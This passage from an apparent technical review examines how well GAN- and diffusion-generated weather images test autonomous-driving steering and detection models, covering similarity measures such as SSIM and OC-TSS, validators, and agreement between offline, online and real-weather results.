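SSIM = [2μ₁μ₂ / (μ₁² + μ₂²)] × [2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)] × r.

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the window in each image, σ₁ and σ₂ are its contrast, and r is the correlation between the two sets of pixels. Identical windows score 1.

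Suppose fog raises the brightness of a window from 100 to 180 and lowers its contrast from 20 to 5, but leaves every edge in place, so that r = 1. The brightness, contrast and structure factors are 0.85, 0.47 and 1, so SSIM is only 0.40 even though nothing has moved. Because any added fog lowers the score, Machiraju and Balasubramanian's scores of about 0.5 between clear and foggy frames do not show whether the translation preserved the road.

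SSIM makes more sense when there is a correct picture to compare with, such as a real photograph of the same scene in fog, but weather testers seldom have one. *Semantically Robust Unpaired Image Translation for Data with Unmatched Semantics Statistics* (2020) had no correct pictures for summer-to-winter and day-to-night translation, so it showed examples instead of measuring whether its new network changed the content of scenes less often, as intended.

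### Which measures follow the driving model's errors?

Lambertenghi and Stocco translated simulator images into realistic ones, rather than sunny frames into bad weather, and had a matching real photograph of each scene as the correct result. For vehicle detection, they used 1,064 pairs from KITTI, a collection of real driving images, and its computer-generated copy. For lane keeping, they used 197 pairs, matched by hand, from a small model car on an indoor track 11 metres long.

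The researchers trained two translation networks, CycleGAN and pix2pix, and saved each at an early, a middle and a late stage of training, which gave them six translators of varying quality for each task, object detection and steering. They then ran the translated images through a detector, YOLOv3, and a steering model based on NVIDIA's 2016 design. Three of the six translators brought the steering model's errors to the level found on real photographs, but only the late CycleGAN did so for the detector, so a translator that is good enough for one task may not be good enough for another.

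Lambertenghi and Stocco then tested whether 13 existing quality measures correlated with the driving models' errors. Of these, none of the ten that score individual images correlated consistently across tasks and translators. With pix2pix, the vehicle detector made slightly larger errors on images with a higher SSIM, whereas a tester would want smaller ones.

FID, KID and the Inception Score rate whole collections of images. Lambertenghi and Stocco found these metrics more promising, but the results for one task did not hold for the other. FID's correlation with the prediction error was 0.64 for lane keeping and 0.24 for vehicle detection. Each translator has only one FID value, though, so each correlation is based on about six points. With so few points, a correlation below about 0.8 could easily be due to chance.

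They next made their own measure by retraining a segmentation network on the classes relevant to each task. Using all of these classes worked little better than existing measures, but using only one, "vehicle" for detection and "road" for lane keeping, worked clearly better. They call this one-class version One Class Targeted Semantic Segmentation (OC-TSS). The table gives each measure's lowest and highest correlation with the prediction error across the six translators. A useful measure should correlate positively with the error, except for SSIM, which should correlate negatively.

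| Measure | Vehicle detection | Lane keeping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SSIM | −0.03 to 0.26 | −0.39 to −0.03 |
| Existing segmentation score | −0.02 to 0.23 | −0.10 to 0.25 |
| Retrained, all relevant classes | −0.09 to 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.20 |
| Retrained, one class (OC-TSS) | 0.15 to 0.57 | 0.31 to 0.44 |

OC-TSS is the only one of the four metrics that always correlates clearly with the errors in the expected direction, but it predicts them only roughly. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation in the errors, and one of 0.31 for about a tenth. That may be enough to choose between translators, as Lambertenghi and Stocco intend, but not to decide whether a particular frame is a fair test.

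### Comparing only the road

For lane keeping, OC-TSS compares two road masks, maps in which the segmentation network has marked each pixel as road (■) or not road (·). In this tiny invented example, the original road is straight and the translation bends its far end to the left:

| Original | Translation | Pixels that differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| · · ■ · · | ■ · · · · | 2 |
| · · ■ · · | · ■ · · · | 2 |
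| · ■ ■ ■ · | · ■ ■ ■ · | 0 |
| · ■ ■ ■ · | · ■ ■ ■ · | 0 |

If the tester counts pixels, 4 out of 20 differ, so the error is 0.20. Identical roads would give 0. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* reverses the scale, so 1 means the same road and this translation would score 0.80. Its system discards every image that scores below a threshold, and the paper reports false positives as low as 3%.

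The example also shows why the threshold is hard to set. A bend appears mostly in the distant part of the road, which covers few pixels. With four more rows of sky above the road, the same bend would produce an error of only 4/40 = 0.10. Masks in bad weather tend to have ragged edges, and a threshold loose enough to allow for them may also accept a bend.

Lane markings do not affect the score, because Lambertenghi and Stocco count them as part of the road. A translation that erased every marking could get a perfect 0, although a steering model may depend on the markings. But snow that covers the edge of the road can change the mask even if the translation is faithful.

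*HG-Lane* (2026) generates snow, rain, fog, night and dusk versions of road images while keeping the lane markings in place, so the original lane labels still apply. Its benchmark has 30,000 images, including some in normal conditions. The paper is mainly about improving lane detectors, and it acknowledges that preserving the labels may introduce some bias in where lanes appear. Real snow also often hides lane markings, so a generated snowy road that keeps them all visible is probably too easy a test.

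The diffusion study protects the road in another way, by repainting only the pixels outside it. The images come from a simulator, so the exact position of the road is known. Of the three methods in the study, this one produced the most valid images, and the validity rates ranged from 52% to 99%. But the road keeps its original surface, so a snowy landscape may surround bare asphalt. An optional refinement step redraws the whole image to blend the two parts, but it can change the shape of the road again.

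### Checking one network with another

A segmentation check has the awkward feature that it relies on another neural network, which may fail in bad weather for the same reasons as the driving model. Suppose a tester has 1,000 snowy translations, and the road is wrong in 100 of them. The driving model violates the relation on all 100, and also makes 45 real errors on the other 900 frames. The tester then applies a fairly good segmentation check:

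| | Before the check | Rejected | Left after the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frames with the wrong road, all violations | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Frames with the right road | 900 | 90 | 810 |
| Real errors among those with the right road | 45 | 30 | 15 |

The check wrongly rejects 90 good frames. These are probably the ones in which the road is hardest to see, so I assume they contain 30 of the 45 real errors. The test therefore loses two thirds of the real errors, and 20 of the 35 violations that remain after the check are still false.

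A segmentation network might also make the opposite mistake and mark a car that nobody can see in the picture, because it responds to a hidden pattern like the one Chu and colleagues found.

Some developers build segmentation into the translator's training. *Bridging Day and Night* uses a discriminator that also labels pixels so that it can detect invented objects and lights in the background, and training then pushes the generator away from them. Detectors trained on the resulting night images improved, particularly on traffic lights. This is a sensible way to improve the images, but it makes a later segmentation check less informative because the generator has already been trained against a similar network. Testers still need people to inspect a sample of both the accepted and the rejected frames.

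### The same output for different reasons

Even if a generated image passes these checks and the driving model's output stays the same, the model may have relied on different image features. It might follow the lane markings in the real frame and the edge of a cloud in the generated one. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*. Like Lambertenghi and Stocco, they studied real and simulator-style images, not weather.

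For each image, they search for a small change that shifts the model's output by a set amount. The pixels that have to change form a map of what the output depends on. They then compare the maps for the real photograph and its generated counterpart.

They tested ten generators on 96 pairs of images with three driving functions: steering, marking the drivable area and marking lane lines. Of the 2,880 cases, 426 ranked well on visual similarity and output agreement but badly on the comparison of maps. The ranks are relative, so this does not mean that 426 images were faulty. But on 60 pairs from other scenes, output agreement was almost uncorrelated with the difference between the maps (−0.07 to −0.02).

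Another of their results matters more for metamorphic tests. Three of the ten generators failed visibly, with an average SSIM of about 0.25, compared with 0.59 for the baseline generator. Yet one of those three had the highest output agreement of all ten for the drivable area (0.58, compared with 0.38 for the baseline), so a tester who looked only at the outputs would have preferred its broken images.

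The maps are uncertain, and Safaei and colleagues warn that two methods of making them did not agree well enough to rank the generators for steering or lane lines. A companion paper, *C-DFF* (2026), uses segmentation to identify which parts of the scene matter more in the synthetic images. For the steering model, it identifies terrain, walls and sky. This finding is tentative because, in a sample of 50 steering images, the search typically missed its target output by 0.40, far more than the paper's yardstick of 0.08.

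In a weather test, a difference between the maps would not always be a fault either, because when snow covers the lane markings, a good steering model has to rely on something else.

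## Do failures on translated images carry over to a moving car and to real bad weather?

Even if a translated snowy image passes every check, a steering model's error on it might not put a car off the road, because the model receives a new image a fraction of a second later and may correct its steering. The error also might not occur in real snow, because a GAN generated the snow in the test image.

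### One large error or many small ones

At 30 km/h, a car whose camera records 20 frames per second travels about 40 centimetres between frames. If the car has 2.8 metres between its axles and the model turns the front wheels 10° too far to the left on one frame, the car would point 1.5° to the left of its lane by the next frame. Even if the model then held the wheels straight instead of steering back, the car would drift only about 22 centimetres in the next second.

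Now suppose the model always errs to the left, but never by more than 0.6°. If nothing corrects this, the car is nearly a metre off course after 2.7 seconds. A model-level test with an error bound of 10° could count the first mistake as a violation but not this one.

Tremblay and colleagues point out that CycleGAN, which translates each frame separately, does not guarantee smoothness over time, whereas their physics-based rain is consistent from frame to frame. If flickering snow pushes the steering 12° to the left on one frame and 12° to the right on the next, a tester counts two violations, but their effects on the car largely cancel out. A small, steady steering error to one side does more harm but may not be counted.

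### How often do the two levels disagree?

Ul Haq and colleagues compared model-level (offline) and system-level (online) results in the simulator PreScan. They generated 90 scenarios that varied 32 properties of the road, traffic, surroundings and weather, including rain, snow and fog. In the offline test, three Udacity models predicted steering angles for images that PreScan had recorded along each route, and PreScan supplied the correct angles. In the online test, each model drove the simulated car along the route.

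A model failed offline if its average error was 2.5° or more. It failed online if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane.

| Model | Failed both | Failed only offline | Failed only online | Passed both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn | 36 | 1 | 40 | 13 |
| Chauffeur | 15 | 0 | 57 | 18 |
| Komanda | 23 | 1 | 53 | 13 |

The two tests disagreed in 46% of scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda, nearly always because the offline test missed a failure. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below 1° on every frame, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to small errors accumulating.

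When a model failed offline, it also failed online in 74 of 76 cases. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models failed 83% of all online tests, so even random predictions of failure would have been right about that often.

The two limits may also be poorly matched. Ul Haq and colleagues chose 2.5° as the error that would take a car a metre off course in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That is right for a car travelling in a straight line at 2.5° to its lane, but a car whose front wheels stay turned by 2.5° follows a curve and ends up almost four metres off course. A matching offline limit would be nearer 0.6° and would have caught more of the failures, though probably with more false alarms. They write that halving the limit to 1.25° does not change their conclusion, but 1.25° is still about twice the matching limit.

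They also looked for conditions in which a tester could safely skip the online test. Their best rule, which covered Chauffeur on straight roads with paved surroundings, predicted agreement correctly only 71% of the time.

### The last three seconds before a failure

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated the comparison and found much closer agreement. They objected that an average over a whole drive can hide a few very bad seconds, and that PreScan's autopilot takes a different path from the model, so the two tests use different images.

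The researchers ran a Donkey Car, an electric model car with a camera, on an 11-metre track and in a simulated copy of it. While Autumn or Chauffeur drove, software distorted the camera images with noise, blur, fog and other effects. For every run that ended off the track, the researchers examined the last three seconds, or 63 frames. They matched each frame with the most similar image in the training data and treated the human driver's steering angle for that image as correct.

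In the simulator, model-level and system-level results agreed in 94% of cases for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur. On the physical car, they agreed in 83% of cases for Autumn and 86% for Chauffeur. The choice of frames made a large difference. When Stocco and colleagues averaged over whole simulator runs, as Ul Haq and colleagues had done, the model-level test missed 11 of Autumn's 18 failures and 9 of Chauffeur's 18. With the three-second window, it missed 2 of Autumn's failures and none of Chauffeur's.

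The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to from these figures. A tester can pick out the last three seconds before a failure only after the car has failed. The frames from those seconds also come from the failing car's own camera, often when the car was already off course. Tests such as DeepRoad use frames from a car that a human kept in its lane, so they contain few off-course views. Stocco and colleagues show that steering models make large errors shortly before the car leaves the road, but they don't show that a tester could have found those errors in an ordinary recording.

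The physical car also made large steering errors without leaving the track. On one bend, Autumn turned the wheels by about 16° where the human driver had turned them by about 10°, and elsewhere it began a left turn a few frames early.

### From a simulated car to a physical one

The same team had earlier tested whether failures in a simulator also occur on a physical car. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used Donkey Car with three steering models and applied 19 image effects, including fog, frost, snow and rain, at five strengths. This gave 285 tests in each environment.

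The result was equally severe on the physical car and in the simulator in 58% of the tests, worse on the physical car in 27%, and worse in the simulator in 15%. The physical car left the track without recovering in 191 tests, compared with 152 for the simulated car.

The weather effects seem to have carried over well. They made the simulated car leave the track in 56 of 60 tests and the physical car in 53. But because nearly every test ended in failure, the two sets of results had little room to differ. Changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation caused failures less often and carried over less well. With these, the simulated car completed 18 of 45 laps without leaving the track, and the physical car only 7.

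The physical car also failed 25 of the 86 tests that the simulated car passed. Stocco and colleagues could predict many of these failures from how uncertain the model had been in the simulator. They measured uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network and recording how much its output varied. Repeating only the 42 most uncertain tests on the physical car would have found 21 of the 25 failures.

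Comparing only steering angles would have been misleading. In normal driving, the angles did not differ significantly between the two environments, but the cars' positions on the track did. The physical car took a less smooth path, with sharper and more frequent corrections.

The car drove on a dry track at no more than 5 km/h while the software drew rain and snow over live camera images, so none of this was a test in real bad weather. Every model was also trained separately for each environment, so the comparison was between two networks of the same design.

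The study does provide a useful check on CycleGAN. The physical car could not measure its position on the track, so the researchers trained a network to estimate it from camera images. The training images came from the simulator, which records the car's exact position, and a CycleGAN made them look like real photographs. On 6,638 real photographs, the network's estimates were wrong by an average of 2.3 centimetres, or 4% of the width of the road. This small error suggests that the CycleGAN did not regularly move the road sideways, since that would have taught the network the wrong positions. However, one short track is a much easier case than snow on public roads.

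### Translated scenes inside a simulator

Testing a moving car on translated images requires translation fast enough to keep up with the car. Diffusion models are too slow for this, and they can draw consecutive frames very differently. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, which Baresi, Hu and colleagues presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in April 2025, describes a way around both problems.

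The researchers start with 2,000 simulator images for each new condition, such as night or a dust storm, and redraw them with a diffusion model. They then train a CycleGAN to imitate the result. The diffusion models take 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per image, while the CycleGAN takes 12 milliseconds. A test run that takes 15.7 minutes without translation takes 16.0 minutes with it. The CycleGAN should also flicker less, although the researchers did not measure this.

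During a test, the simulator produces a camera image, the CycleGAN translates it, and the steering model responds to the translated image. The simulator then moves the car accordingly and produces the next image, so the car can drift, recover or crash. The translation doesn't change the simulator's road or physics.

Baresi and colleagues compared three ways of redrawing the images. Instruction editing changes the whole image according to a written command, such as "change season to autumn". Inpainting repaints everything except the road. The third method is inpainting plus the refinement step that blends the road in with its surroundings.

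The validator discards any image whose road scores below 0.9 on OC-TSS. To test it, the researchers showed people 108 pairs of images, half of which it had accepted, and asked whether both showed the same road. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on an answer for 87 pairs:

| | People said same road | People said different road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Validator accepted | 48 | 3 |
| Validator rejected | 16 | 20 |

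Baresi and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 3%, calculated by dividing the three wrongly accepted images by all 87 pairs. Other figures are more useful to a tester. Of the accepted images, 6% showed a different road. The validator missed 13% of the images with a changed road and rejected a quarter of the good ones. These figures exclude the 21 pairs on which people could not agree, which were probably the hardest. People also judged only the diffusion models' images, not the CycleGAN copies used in the driving tests.

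### Six hundred failures

The researchers ran four steering models through nine conditions in Udacity's simulator, with each condition drawn in three ways. In the resulting 108 simulations, the cars left their lane or hit something 600 times. The conditions fall into three groups by how much they differ from the models' training images: familiar (sunny weather, summer and afternoon), intermediate (autumn, desert and winter) and unfamiliar (dust storm, forest and night).

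| Method | Images the validator rejected | Failures, familiar | Failures, intermediate | Failures, unfamiliar | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction editing | 48% | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | under 1% | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 12% | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

The simulator's own weather and lighting produced 31 failures. Baresi and colleagues conclude that their method finds about 20 times as many, but they tested each new condition in three versions, which must account for part of the difference.

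A sunny scene redrawn as a sunny scene should be easy for these models, but the familiar conditions still caused 69 failures in 36 simulations. Baresi and colleagues count these as weaknesses in the models. The failures could equally be a rough measure of how much damage the redrawing itself does, since a summer afternoon should not make a car leave its lane.

Instruction editing caused more than two thirds of all failures, although people rated its images the least realistic of the three. Baresi and colleagues suggest that unrealistic images may mislead a model even when they show the road correctly. They also found that the instruction-edited images differed most from the training data.

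A third possible explanation is that the validator accepted more images that show the wrong road. If its error rates in the survey also apply to instruction editing, about 9% of the accepted images would show a changed road. A single such frame would do little harm to a moving car, but consecutive frames look alike, so a mistake in one is likely to recur in the next.

Inpainting may also be too easy a test because it leaves the road surface unchanged, so some of the extra failures with instruction editing could be genuine.

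Instruction editing caused 77% of the three convolutional models' failures but only 38% of the fourth model's. The fourth is a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to one another more directly. Odd textures may have affected the convolutional models more than the transformer. A developer could investigate this by having people rate the frames from just before each failure.

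Retraining gives some evidence that the failures are not all specific to one image generator. After the researchers trained the models further on a mixture of original and redrawn images, failures in the simulator's own conditions fell by 35% on average, and by up to 82% in fog. The simulator's fog came from a different program than the redrawn images, so what the models learned applied beyond one generator, though both kinds of image were artificial.

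Baresi and colleagues also tried the method on InterFuser, a system for city driving that uses three cameras and a laser scanner. In ten scenarios in the simulator CARLA, InterFuser ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles on redrawn images, and did neither on the originals. The validator checked which pixels belonged to a traffic light, to confirm that the lights were still in place, but it did not check their colour. A red light that had faded to grey could therefore pass, so someone would need to look at those 25 cases to see whether this happened.

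The researchers left out rain and snow because they reduce grip, but they included winter, and those images may well show snow beside the road. Adding snow to the images would not have made the simulated road slippery, because the simulator's physics would not have changed. A car could therefore have stayed on the road through a bend in the test at a speed that might make it slide off in real snow.

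### Violations as warnings of a crash

The digital-twin study by Zhang and colleagues (not the DeepRoad team) looked for violations before crashes in recordings of simulated drives. The model's responses to the altered images never controlled the car, so the study tests whether violations can warn of a crash but doesn't test whether snow causes one.

All three of the study's relations require the steering to stay nearly the same. Adding snow flagged 141 of the 196 crashes, slightly changing the background flagged 137, and narrowing the lane flagged 135, so the snow itself contributed very little. A model that is about to crash is probably already unstable, so almost any small change to the image shifts its output. Many of the recordings also had rain, snow, fog or darkness in them before Stable Diffusion XL changed them.

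One part of the method would be useful in other weather tests. Zhang and colleagues average the model's output over several frames,

S̄(t) = average of the outputs over the last w frames,

and compare this average for the original and the altered video. If flicker makes the two outputs differ by +12°, −12°, +12° and −12° on four frames, the averages are equal and there is no violation. A steady difference of 12° still counts. This is closer to how a car responds, although it can also hide a short but dangerous swerve.

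Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025) had planned a different third relation in an earlier proposal, *AI-Augmented Metamorphic Testing for Comprehensive Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*. It would have reversed the direction of the lane and required the steering to reverse too, which would catch a model that always steers 5° to the left.

### Real rain and real night

A tester has to run the same model on translated and real weather to find out whether errors in one predict errors in the other. Tremblay and colleagues did this for rain with the object detector YOLOv2. They divided the nuScenes driving dataset into clear and rainy images, and checked each image's label against historical weather records for its time and GPS position.

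In real rain, the detector's mean average precision (mAP) halved, from 32.5% to 16.3%. (A separate table in the paper gives 24.7% and 11.1%, a similar relative drop.) The heaviest simulated rain lowered the detector's clear-weather score by about 40%, less than real rain did, and simulated rain combined with a CycleGAN's wet scenes lowered it by nearly 80%. The CycleGAN alone lowered it less than the heaviest simulated rain did, so its effect was probably milder than that of real rain.

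This comparison is rough because the real rainy test set has only 609 images from 15 scenes, and they show different streets and traffic from the clear images. The real images also have drops on the lens but no visible falling rain, so the combined method tested something absent from them. The CycleGAN was unusually likely to do well because it had trained on other rainy images from the same dataset.

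Which method imitates rain best also depends on the task. For a network that estimates distances, real rain raised the error only from 2.96% to 3.53%. The CycleGAN's rain also had a slight effect, but the combined method's rain, at 100 mm per hour, raised the error to 8.9%. A tester who used the combined images would have greatly overestimated the effect of the real rain.

People's ratings of realism also did not indicate how much damage each method would do. Sixty-seven participants rated realism on a scale from 0 to 1. Real rain scored 0.77, the CycleGAN 0.68, the combined method 0.52 and simulated rain 0.44. The combined method did the most damage but ranked second of the three artificial methods for realism.

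Retraining provides another test of whether a detector fails on artificial rain for the same reasons as on real rain. If it does, learning to handle one should help with the other. Retraining on the combined images raised the detector's mAP on such images by 14.2 points, from 7.5% to 21.7%, but raised its mAP on real rain by only 3.4 points, from 16.3% to 19.7%. Retraining on the CycleGAN's images alone raised mAP on real rain by 1.8 points. Some of what the detector learned therefore carried over, but most of it seems to have been specific to the artificial images.

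The night-time comparison by Xu and colleagues warrants similar caution because the averages on translated and real images were nearly equal, but results differed greatly between cars, motorbikes and large vehicles.

### A comparison for steering

These comparisons concern detectors and distance estimates. DeepRoad left the question open for steering because its real rain and snow videos had no recorded steering angles. A tester could answer it by driving the same route twice, once in dry weather and once in snow, and recording the human driver's steering both times. A network would translate the dry recording into snow, and the steering model would process both the translated recording and the real snow recording.

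The tester should then compare where the errors occur, not only how many there are. Suppose the route has 200 sections, and the model makes large errors on 30 of them in translated snow and 40 in real snow. By chance, about 6 sections would have large errors in both. If 24 do, then 80% of the sections where the model failed in translated snow were also failures in real snow, and the test found 60% of the real failures. If only 6 do, the test was no better than chance at locating the real failures, even though the totals of 30 and 40 look similar.

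The human driver's steering in the snow would also show whether the correct angle had changed, for example because drivers were following tyre tracks. The comparison would still be at model level, so it would not show whether the errors put a car off the road. That would require letting the model drive on a snowy test track, where it would also have to handle the loss of grip.
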